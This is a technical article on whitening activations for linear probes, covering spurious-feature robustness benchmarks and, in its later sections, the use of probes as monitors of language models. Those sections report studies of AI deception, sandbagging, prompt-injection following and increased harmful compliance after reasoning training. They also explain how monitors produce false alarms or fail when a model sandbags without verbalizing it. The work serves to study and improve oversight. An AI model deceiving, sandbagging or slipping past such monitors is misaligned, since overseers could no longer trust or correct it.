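The sum of *v*ₖ² is also the average squared score over the training examples. Penalizing large scores on unwhitened activations therefore has the same effect as penalizing large weights on whitened ones, and is a special case of an earlier method called spectral decoupling. This also suggests why whitening might help. Suppose the feature we want contributes *m* towards the correct answer on every example, while a spurious feature adds *s* on most examples and subtracts *s* on the exceptions. If every example needs a score of at least 1 in the correct direction, *m* must be at least 1 + *s*, and most examples then score at least 1 + 2*s*.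 The average squared score is therefore lowest when *s* is zero, meaning the probe ignores the spurious feature.

### Artificial data with a known shortcut

Holstege and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with a core feature and a spurious one. The core feature equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The spurious feature equals a second attribute plus the same amount of noise, all multiplied by 5. This attribute matches the label 90% of the time in training (a correlation of 0.8) but only half the time in testing. Up to about 2,000 further coordinates contain only noise.

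Getting a score of 1 from the core feature requires a weight of about 1, which adds 1 to the squared length of the weights. Getting the same score from the spurious feature requires a weight of 0.2, which adds only 0.04. The spurious feature indicates the wrong label for 100 of the 1,000 training examples, but the classifier can memorize these exceptions. Each example's noise vector has a squared length of about 400 and is roughly at right angles to the others, so raising one example's score by 2 adds about 2²/400 = 0.01, and memorizing all the exceptions would add about 1. Mixing both features adds less than either strategy alone, so the classifier uses both. The noise it memorizes doesn't help it classify new examples.

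Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy on the shifted test data when there were fewer noise coordinates than training examples. When there were more, it still did much better than no preprocessing.

A theorem in the paper covers the case with more noise coordinates than examples. As both numbers grow in a fixed ratio, the weights that the maximum-margin classifier learns on whitened data, converted back to the original coordinates, approach

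$$w_{\text{core}}\to\frac{\zeta-\rho^2}{\zeta^2-\rho^2},\qquad w_{\text{spurious}}\to\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\gamma\,(\zeta^2-\rho^2)},\qquad \zeta=1+\sigma^2$$

where ρ is the correlation between the attribute and the label in training, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and γ is the scale of the spurious feature. For ρ = 0.8, σ = 0.1 and γ = 5, the core weight is 0.37/0.3801, or about 0.97, and the spurious weight is 0.008/1.9005, or about 0.004. Since the spurious feature's values are about five times as large, it contributes about 0.02 to a typical score, compared with 0.97 from the core feature.

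The proof shows that the classifier in this setting is the covariance-corrected direction from the previous section, computed with the covariance of all the activations. The two limits are the weights that least squares would give the two features with unlimited data. A feature's contribution to a least-squares score depends on how useful the feature is for prediction, regardless of its scale. If σ were 1 instead of 0.1, the core feature would contribute about 0.40 to a typical score and the spurious one 0.24. Whitening therefore removes only the part of a probe's reliance on a spurious feature that comes from the feature's variance.

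Whitening can also increase the probe's reliance on the spurious feature, because the feature's contribution after whitening doesn't depend on γ. If γ were 0.2, the ordinary penalty would limit the probe's use of the feature, and whitening would remove that effect.

### Birds, faces and sentence pairs

Holstege and colleagues then used three standard benchmarks, in which an attribute is correlated with the label in both the training and validation data.

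| Benchmark | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | A negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs with a negation word in which the first sentence implies the second |

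They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on each set of images and BERT on the sentence pairs, froze the networks, and fitted logistic regression to the last layer's activations. For each kind of preprocessing, they chose the penalty strength from 24 values using validation accuracy averaged over the classes, without any information about the spurious attribute. They repeated the procedure with ten random seeds for ResNet-50 and five for BERT.

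The main measure was worst-group accuracy, which is the probe's lowest accuracy on any group of test examples that share a label and an attribute, such as waterbirds on land. A probe that used only the background would classify 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly but have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardization. It also significantly improved accuracy on CelebA over both, but the differences on MultiNLI were not significant. Average accuracy over groups followed the same pattern. Results were similar with newer networks (a vision transformer and DeBERTa), except that whitening and standardization performed about equally well on CelebA.

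To check the explanation, the researchers measured the variance of the activations along each probe's direction, *w*ᵀΣ*w*/*w*ᵀ*w*. Probes fitted without preprocessing were aligned with the highest-variance directions. The variance was much lower for probes fitted after whitening, once they were converted back to the original coordinates.

This fits the theory but doesn't explain all the results. Standardization also lowered the variance along the probe's direction, though less than whitening did. But on Waterbirds it did about 10 points worse than no preprocessing, so lower variance isn't enough to make a probe more robust. On MultiNLI, whitening lowered the variance without changing worst-group accuracy. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature there, and that a probe may need them to recognize how two sentences are related.

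They acknowledge more generally that their approach assumes high-variance features are spurious, which isn't always true. Dragutinović and colleagues found the same dependence on variance in optimizers, where Muon avoided a spurious pixel better than SGD only when the pixel was bright.

### Adding whitening to other remedies

Several existing methods also try to make the last layer more robust. Holstege and colleagues added whitening to three of them:

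- Deep Feature Reweighting fits probes to small samples with equal numbers from every group, so it needs labels for the spurious attribute.
- Automatic Feature Reweighting gives more weight to examples for which the original network assigned a low probability to the correct class.
- NeuronTune removes units whose activations are unusually large on misclassified examples.

Most of the improvement was on Waterbirds, where whitening raised worst-group accuracy over both alternatives for the two reweighting methods, but only over standardization for NeuronTune. On the other two benchmarks, the only significant change was a 0.8-point loss with NeuronTune on MultiNLI. Average accuracy over groups also fell by up to 0.8 points in a few comparisons on CelebA. The researchers think whitening adds little in these cases because the existing methods have already moved the probe away from high-variance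 directions.

The gain with Deep Feature Reweighting is also surprising because we would expect whitening to do severe damage with so few examples. The rarest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 13 photographs, so a sample balanced across the four groups can contain at most 52, while ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 units. The researchers may have limited the damage by averaging ten probes fitted to different samples and by adjusting the covariance estimates as described below.

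When labels for the spurious attribute are available, whitening can also target that attribute directly. *Controllable Feature Whitening for Hyperparameter-Free Bias Mitigation* (Cho, Cho et al., 2025) uses whitening to remove the linear correlation between features for the intended label and features for the spurious attribute. The attribute need not have high variance, but the researcher must know what it is.

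### Estimating the smallest variances

Whitening magnifies a direction too much when its estimated variance is too low, and this error is largest when the numbers of features and examples are about equal. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and each has a true variance of 1. With 990 features and 1,000 examples, the smallest estimated variance would be around 0.000025, and whitening would stretch that direction about 200 times. With only 100 features and the same number of examples, the smallest estimated variance would be about 0.47, and whitening would stretch that direction about 1.5 times.

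When features clearly outnumber examples, whitening drops the directions whose estimated variance is exactly zero, and the remaining variance estimates are no longer close to zero. The classifier can then fit the data with small weights on many noise directions.

According to the theorem's formula for the noise weights, the problem can become severe when noise coordinates only slightly outnumber examples. The noise adds a random amount to the score of a new example, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 when there are twice as many noise coordinates as examples and about 0.99 when there are only 1% more. In the second case, the standard deviation is slightly larger than the core feature's contribution of 0.97, and accuracy would fall to about 84%. In the simulations, whitening with the unadjusted covariance also performed poorly when the number of noise coordinates equaled the number of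 examples.

Holstege and colleagues therefore applied shrinkage to the estimated eigenvalues. Without it, given the number of features and examples in Waterbirds, the estimates would range from about 0.12 to 2.7 even if every true eigenvalue were 1. They used a nonlinear estimator that Ledoit and Wolf published in 2020, which adjusts each eigenvalue separately, whereas regularized ZCA adds the same constant to all of them. The adjustments are designed to minimize the squared error of the whole covariance matrix when the numbers of features and examples are both large. The estimator leaves the estimated eigenvectors unchanged, so it can't correct errors in their directions.

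Shrinkage mattered less on the real benchmarks than in the simulations. It raised average accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, but not significantly. It made almost no difference on MultiNLI, because there are about 268 examples for each of BERT's 768 features. With that much data, estimates of eigenvalues whose true value is 1 would range only from about 0.88 to 1.13, even without shrinkage.

### How whitening can both harm and help

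Wadia and colleagues found that whitening harms generalization, but they tested it on different data from Holstege and colleagues. In both papers, whitening stops training from using the relative variances of different directions. Wadia and colleagues used test examples from the same distribution as the training examples, where a feature that worked in training keeps working. Holstege and colleagues measured accuracy on the groups for which a strong feature stops working.

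Which probe is more accurate can depend on how often the background matches the bird. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an ordinary probe classifies 99% of birds correctly when the background matches and 70% when it doesn't, while a whitened probe gets 96% and 85%. If 5% of backgrounds don't match, as in the training data, the ordinary probe is more accurate overall, with 97.6% against 95.5%. If half don't match, the whitened probe is more accurate, with 90.5% against 84.5%. The whitened probe is more accurate when more than one in six backgrounds don't match.

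Holstege and colleagues report accuracy for the worst group and averaged equally over groups, but not for data with the same mix of groups as the training set. So their results don't show how much whitening lowers accuracy when that mix stays the same.

In *Kernel-Whitening*, Gao, Dou and colleagues (2022) whitened BERT's sentence embeddings while fine-tuning the network on three tasks. They tested it on both ordinary data and data designed to make shortcuts fail. In MultiNLI, for example, sentences that share many words are more likely to imply one another, and the HANS test set removes that association. The table shows the results for plain linear whitening, averaged over four random seeds.

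| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary test data | Accuracy on data that breaks the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 84.3% → 83.7% | HANS: 61.1% → 70.4% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 85.4% → 85.9% | FEVER Symmetric, version 1: 55.2% → 65.9% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 91.0% → 87.3% | PAWS, duplicates: 96.9% → 75.3% |
| | | PAWS, non-duplicates: 9.8% → 41.3% |

In the first two tasks, whitening improved accuracy on the shifted data by about 10 points and changed accuracy on ordinary data by less than one point. The third result is less favorable because much of the gain on non-duplicates came from labeling fewer pairs as duplicates, which made the network less accurate on real duplicates. Average accuracy across the two types rose only from 53% to 58%, and guessing would give 50%.

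Whitening improved accuracy on HANS, but the newer paper found no significant change on MultiNLI. The spurious feature in HANS was shared words instead of negation, and Gao and colleagues whitened the embeddings during fine-tuning, so the network could adapt. They also reduced the embeddings from 768 dimensions to 384. Accuracy on HANS was still 69.9% with only 64 dimensions, so nearly all of the gain was possible without whitening every direction.

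Whitening can also help without a shift in the data. In the experiment with Deep Feature Reweighting, the training samples were balanced so that the background no longer predicted the bird, and whitening still improved accuracy averaged equally over groups. This may be because the fine-tuned network still represented the background strongly. The background would then be high-variance noise for the probe, and the useful signal would be in lower-variance directions. Yoshida and Nitanda found that whitening can help under this condition even when the training and test data have the same distribution.

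### Do spurious features have high variance?

Work on self-supervised networks provides some support for the assumption that spurious attributes lie along strong directions and the intended label along weaker ones. *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (2023) infers this from the observation that linear classifiers quickly pick up spurious attributes but don't learn enough about the label. *Spectral Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Spurious Features* (Ghanooni, Wagner and colleagues) also reports that spurious features tend to dominate the directions that contrastive networks learn early.

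*Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization* (Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) applies this observation to training the network itself. It adds a regularization term that pushes the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix towards equality. This made two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and SimSiam, more robust to spurious correlations and improved their performance on new tasks, without labels for the spurious features. The approach may help a network learn features that it would otherwise miss, but it requires retraining the network, whereas whitening can be applied to a frozen layer.

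*Self-supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization* (2024) tested the opposite of whitening. Forcing a network's features to be more correlated quickly lowered its accuracy on examples where the spurious attribute pointed to the wrong answer. This suggests that correlated features can cause reliance on a shortcut as well as accompany it.

Evidence from a language model is less encouraging. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to recognize deception in role-playing scenarios, then tested them on other kinds of deception. A probe on all the activations had an AUC of 0.71 for false reports about insider trading and 0.61 for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

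Yoo and Skapars then used labeled examples from each new dataset to find which of the 100 highest-variance principal components of the standardized role-playing activations transferred best. Probes trained on about 15 components chosen this way reached 0.93 and 0.83. Probes trained on the same number of highest-variance components did far worse, so high variance didn't identify the components that transferred, though low variance wouldn't necessarily have identified them either. They didn't test whitening.

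Choosing components by meaning worked better than choosing them by variance. A language model read the role-playing examples with the highest and lowest values on each component and rated how well the contrast between them would carry over to other situations. A probe on the 19 highest-rated components reached 0.88 for insider trading but only 0.66 for sandbagging. This method needed no data from the new situations, but it relied on the language model to recognize which contrasts were specific to role-playing.

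## What probe scores show when probes are used as monitors

Yoo and Skapars scored their deception probes by AUC, which depends only on how a probe ranks examples. Monitoring also requires deciding whether to raise an alarm while the language model is running, and every false alarm interrupts a user or takes up a reviewer's time.

### From a score to an alarm

To build a monitor, researchers collect texts with and without the behavior they want to catch, run the model on them, record the activations at one or more layers, and fit a probe. They then set a threshold using separate harmless texts, so that only a small share of these score above it. In use, the probe computes a score for each token or passage and raises an alarm when the score passes the threshold. This adds little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

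Harmful requests are rare, so very few harmless texts can score above the threshold, or false alarms will far outnumber correct ones. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful conversations but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 conversations, it raises about 9 correct alarms and 500 false ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe that uses activations from all layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with a threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. At that rate, the same 10,000 conversations would produce about 10 false alarms.

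In a more recent monitor, the rate of false alarms varied about tenfold between two sets of harmless data. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small network on over a million labeled passages to detect cyberattacks carried out with Reflection AI's model Beam. Their probe is nonlinear and carries information forward from earlier tokens. They set the thresholds so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On test data, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations. With the same thresholds, it flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions from another source and 5.73% of harmless questions about cybersecurity.

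*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found in several tests that a high AUC doesn't guarantee useful alarms. One monitor, which combined activations with text features to detect high-stakes requests, had an AUC of 0.957. But it detected only 64% of those requests when its threshold was set to allow at most 5% false alarms. The threshold was stricter than necessary, since fewer than 1% of the other requests exceeded it.

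In another test, an AI agent received tool results containing hidden malicious instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them. A probe on averaged activations had an AUC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 cases at the 5% false-alarm setting. Two other activation-based monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to give 10%. A text-only monitor also reached 20%, so the excess false alarms weren't specific to monitors that use activations.

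Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each independent check has a 40% chance of raising at least one over ten checks. Gao also calculates how many independent harmless cases researchers need to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false alarm rate within a given limit. The minimum is 59 for a limit of 5%, and the same formula gives 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Tokens from the same text don't count as independent cases, for the reasons given in the section on econometrics.

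Whitening can improve a probe's AUC without making it a better monitor. Gao found that a different change to training lowered AUC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% setting from 78% to 81% and reduced false alarms. A comparison of whitened and unwhitened monitors should report detection and false-alarm rates at a threshold fixed in advance.

### Good scores from random networks

A probe can detect a property reliably and still be weak evidence of how the network represents it. Alain and Bengio's probes worked well even on a small network with random weights. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a general reason. A wide random network computes so many different nonlinear functions of its input that some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth property of the input, whether or not the network has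 learned anything about that property.

They therefore propose a reverse test, which predicts the activations from the properties. With *x* for the activations, *x̄* for their average, and *y* for the values of the properties, the score is

$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-Ay-\mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

where least squares determines *A* and μ. This is the share of the activations' variance that the properties explain linearly. In the two-unit layer from the first section, a property equal to the difference between the units has a perfect forward score, because a probe can compute it exactly. Its reverse score is only 0.1, since that direction has 10% of the variance. A property equal to the sum of the units also has a perfect forward score, but its reverse score is 0.9.

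In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues passed two random numbers through 256 fixed cosine functions and trained a network 1,024 units wide to recover the numbers from the result. They trained it with and without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The forward score was 1.000 both times, but the reverse score was 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without it. An untrained network of the same width had a forward score of about 1 and a reverse score of about 0.2. The researchers suggest that weight decay matters because a property in a low-variance direction requires large weights in the final layer. Ridge probes favor high-variance directions for the same reason.

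They then tested DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, on drawings with 12 known positions of people and animals. The forward score was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights, though a better-tuned penalty raised the random-weight score to 0.66. The reverse scores were 0.18 and 0.02, respectively. Training made the positions much more prominent, but most of the variance still came from something else.

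A high reverse score doesn't show that a network has learned the properties either. On dSprites, a set of very simple images, the random network scored 0.61 and the trained one 0.09. Position and size account for much of the variation between such images, and a random network whose activations stay close to its input keeps that variation.

A probe with a low reverse score can still be a good monitor. A rare harmful behavior will probably account for very little of the variance in a general-purpose model, but a monitor only has to detect it. In another of the paper's tests, which is more relevant to monitoring, the researchers trained a probe on drawings in one visual style and tested it on drawings in another. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. Apart from the simulation, the researchers tested only vision models, so the numbers may not carry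 over to language models.

### What whitening does to the reverse score

Kutluozen and colleagues also compute the reverse score after keeping only the strongest *m* principal components and whitening them. Whitening gives every component equal weight, so the score is the share of variance that the properties explain, averaged over the components. They warn that this score falls as *m* grows, even in a network whose activations consist almost entirely of the properties.

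They illustrate this with three properties and a little noise that is equally strong in all directions. The whitened score is above 0.95 with *m* = 3 but below 0.30 with *m* = 64, because whitening scales 61 directions of tiny noise up to full variance. In DINOv3, the whitened score fell from 0.26 with 12 components to 0.17 with 32 and 0.009 with all 768. Someone who saw only the last figure might conclude that the model hardly represents position.

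The highest possible score with all 768 components is 12/768, or 0.016, because 12 properties can fully explain at most 12 uncorrelated directions. If the properties are uncorrelated, the fully whitened reverse score is the average forward score multiplied by 12/768. With unlimited data and an unpenalized probe, it therefore adds no information to the forward score. Full whitening removes the differences in variance that the reverse test is supposed to measure, so the researchers recommend looking at the score when *m* is close to the number of properties.

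### Probes that detect the wording

Texts that show a behavior often also mention it. A test of sandbagging may tell the model in its system prompt to perform badly, and a model that reasons in writing may describe its plan. A probe can then get a high score by detecting those words. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tested this for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Removing the textual evidence lowered AUC by 8 to 38 points across settings.

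The researchers also trained models to show a behavior without putting it into words. On these models, AUC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 (practically chance) for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the ordinary evaluations with the text left in. The missing words may not explain the whole drop, because these models might also represent the behavior differently from the original ones.

Whitening can't solve this problem because it doesn't use labels or any other information about which feature the researcher wants. Suppose one feature of the activations equals the behavior (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A second feature equals the presence of telltale text (also +1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the text and behavior always occur together in training. The best linear probe gives the text feature 25 times as much weight because it has less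 noise. If the text is then absent from every test example, the probe's AUC falls from nearly 1 to 0.71, although the behavior feature alone would still give more than 0.99. Whitening the activations and refitting the best probe gives the same predictions.

The mean-difference direction happens to do better here. It weights the two features equally and keeps an AUC above 0.99, but its AUC would be 0.56 if the values of the text feature were ten times as large. Neither direction is reliable unless some training examples separate the text from the behavior. The benchmarks on which whitening improved worst-group accuracy contained such examples, like the 56 waterbirds on land. Researchers who build monitors can create them, for instance by including texts that discuss sandbagging when the model is not sandbagging.

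### Angles between directions

Researchers often compare two directions by their cosine similarity, for example to find out whether two probes detect the same property. The result can depend heavily on whether they whiten the activations first. In the two-unit layer, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0 before whitening and −0.8 after.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used whitened cosines to study why training on harmless reasoning problems can make a model less safe. After such training, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, and from 13.3% to 25.3% in one with 7 billion. At each layer of the original models, the researchers computed a safety direction *s*, the average difference between refusing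 and complying, and a reasoning direction *r*, based on the difference between correct and incorrect solutions. Their measure was

$$\cos_w(r,s)=\frac{r^{T}\Sigma^{-1}s}{\sqrt{r^{T}\Sigma^{-1}r}\,\sqrt{s^{T}\Sigma^{-1}s}}$$

which is the ordinary cosine after whitening both directions. The table gives some of the values, with layers numbered from 0.

| Layer | Whitened cosine, 3 billion parameters | Whitened cosine, 7 billion parameters |
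| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.47 | +0.26 |
| 4 | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| 10 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 20 | −0.09 | −0.31 |
| 26 | −0.16 | −0.75 |
| Last (35 or 27) | −0.03 | −0.71 |

The whitened cosine is the correlation between the scores of the two covariance-corrected probes. A step along *r* changes the activations' projection onto *s* by an amount that depends on the ordinary cosine, which can have the opposite sign. In the two-unit layer, for example, (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) have an ordinary cosine of +0.45 and a whitened cosine of −0.45. Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that improving reasoning moves the activations away from safety therefore doesn't follow from the negative whitened cosines alone.

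The researchers also measured the movement directly by projecting the change in activations onto the safety direction. In the layers they considered most relevant to safety, the larger model's activations moved away from safety in every layer. In the smaller model, the sign of the projection varied between layers and the average was close to zero, so the direct evidence for their account is stronger in the larger model.

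Estimation error is another reason for caution. Each covariance matrix was computed from 600 prompts, although the models have 2,048 and 3,584 activation coordinates. At least 1,449 directions in the smaller model and 2,985 in the larger one therefore had an estimated variance of zero. Adding a constant of 0.001 to every variance made the matrices invertible, but the constant also determined the result in those directions.

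*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) compares probe weights using Σ where Zhu and colleagues use Σ⁻¹, because whitening changes probe weights and displacements in opposite ways. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores. For weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the two-unit layer, it is +0.8, the correlation between the units.

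This correlation predicts how well a probe will transfer to new data. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ten truthfulness datasets using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured the cosine between each probe and one trained on the target dataset, weighted by the target's covariance. This weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUC across pairs of datasets, while the ordinary cosine explained 44%. For eight general language datasets, the figures were 94% and 6%. A version that used each coordinate's variance but ignored correlations explained almost nothing on those eight datasets. The method needs labeled examples from the target data, so it can't be used to predict failures on unlabeled data.

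### Detecting a behavior and removing it

A probe used as a monitor can stay accurate while the model's behavior changes. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a probe that classified requests as harmful or harmless remained about 98% accurate after the reasoning training, although the models complied with harmful requests more often. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

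One way to test whether a model uses a direction is to delete it from the activations and see whether the behavior stops. In 2026 an independent researcher posted such a test on an online forum, covering refusal in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B, and sycophancy in Llama 3. For refusal in Llama 3, deleting either the mean difference or the logistic regression direction reduced the behavior. Only the logistic regression direction worked for refusal in Gemma 2, and only the mean difference worked for sycophancy in Llama 3. In Mistral 7B the mean difference failed, and so did logistic regression at three of four checkpoints. Most of these directions detected the behavior well, but this didn't predict whether deleting them would reduce it.

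In the example of true and false statements from the section on probe directions, the class averages still differ after we delete the covariance-corrected direction (1.1, −1), and a new probe can classify 68% of statements correctly, down from 99%. Deleting the mean difference (1, 0) instead leaves only the second unit, which contains no information about truth. But in a real model, the mean difference may also include an unrelated feature that happens to differ between the classes.

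The forum post tried to correct for this by removing the strongest direction of variation within the classes before recomputing the mean difference. It called this whitening, although the method doesn't equalize variation in the remaining directions. In Gemma, deleting the original mean difference raised the refusal rate by 3 points, while deleting the recomputed one lowered it by 17. When the two versions were similar, the original worked better. The post's rule for choosing between them comes from the same 22 cases used to evaluate it, so it still needs a test on new models. A failed deletion is also hard to interpret, because later layers may restore the deleted information.

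### When the covariance changes after calibration

A whitening matrix fits the data used to compute it. If activations along a direction have a variance of 0.2 in the calibration data, whitening multiplies them by 2.24. If their variance in deployment is 1, the whitened variance is 5 instead of the intended 1, and distances and scores that depend on this direction grow accordingly.

A change in correlation can do as much damage, even if every unit keeps the same variance. In the example of true and false statements, the covariance-corrected probe subtracts the second unit from the first to cancel their shared noise. Suppose we use this probe to flag false statements, with a threshold that flags 5% of true ones. If each unit is as noisy in deployment as before but the noise is no longer shared, the subtraction adds noise instead of canceling it.

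| Probe | False statements flagged, before → after | True statements flagged, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariance-corrected | 99.8% → 82% | 5% → 31% |
| Mean difference | 60% → 60% | 5% → 5% |

The corrected probe is far better as long as the correlations stay the same, but it produces six times as many false alarms once they disappear. Comparing the covariance matrices of the calibration and deployment data would reveal the change without labels, but standardizing the units or checking their variances would not.

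We could also update the probe without labels, provided the difference between the class averages hasn't changed. Multiplying the old mean difference by the inverse of the *new* covariance matrix gives (1, 0), the best direction for the new data. Updating the whitening matrix but keeping the old whitened weights gives a probe that classifies 79% of statements correctly, compared with 83% for the best one. Both probes need a new threshold.

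Probes get worse when the data change. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems, MATH, had an AUC of only 0.63 on another, GSM8K, with the same model. A probe that used activations expressed relative to a set of reference examples reached 0.75. The comparison involved no whitening, so it doesn't show how much of the poor transfer came from a change in covariance.

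The closest evidence on whitening comes from a study of detectors of unusual behavior by the research group EleutherAI. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer questions accurately when the prompt contained certain names and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained others. They estimated the mean and covariance of the activations from easy questions with accurate answers, then tried to detect when the model was following the unreliable rule on hard questions with new names. Their main measure was the Mahalanobis distance, an activation vector's distance from the mean after whitening.

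This detector had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.85 for a method that looks for isolated points among the unwhitened activations. The first detector's 0.02 advantage over the second is weak evidence for whitening, because they also define an unusual point differently. Unlike a probe, neither learned from labeled examples of the unwanted behavior. A third method, which also used statistics from the test data, reached 0.94. It whitened the test activations with the old covariance and gave extra weight to directions in which they still varied strongly.

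No published study of monitors appears to compare whitened and unwhitened probes after a change in covariance. Holstege and colleagues compared such probes when a spurious feature stopped predicting the label, but their probes classified birds, faces and sentence pairs, with no limit on false alarms. A direct test would fit both probes to the same activations and labels, set their thresholds to meet the same false-alarm limit, and then measure detections and false alarms on data from a different source without further adjustment.
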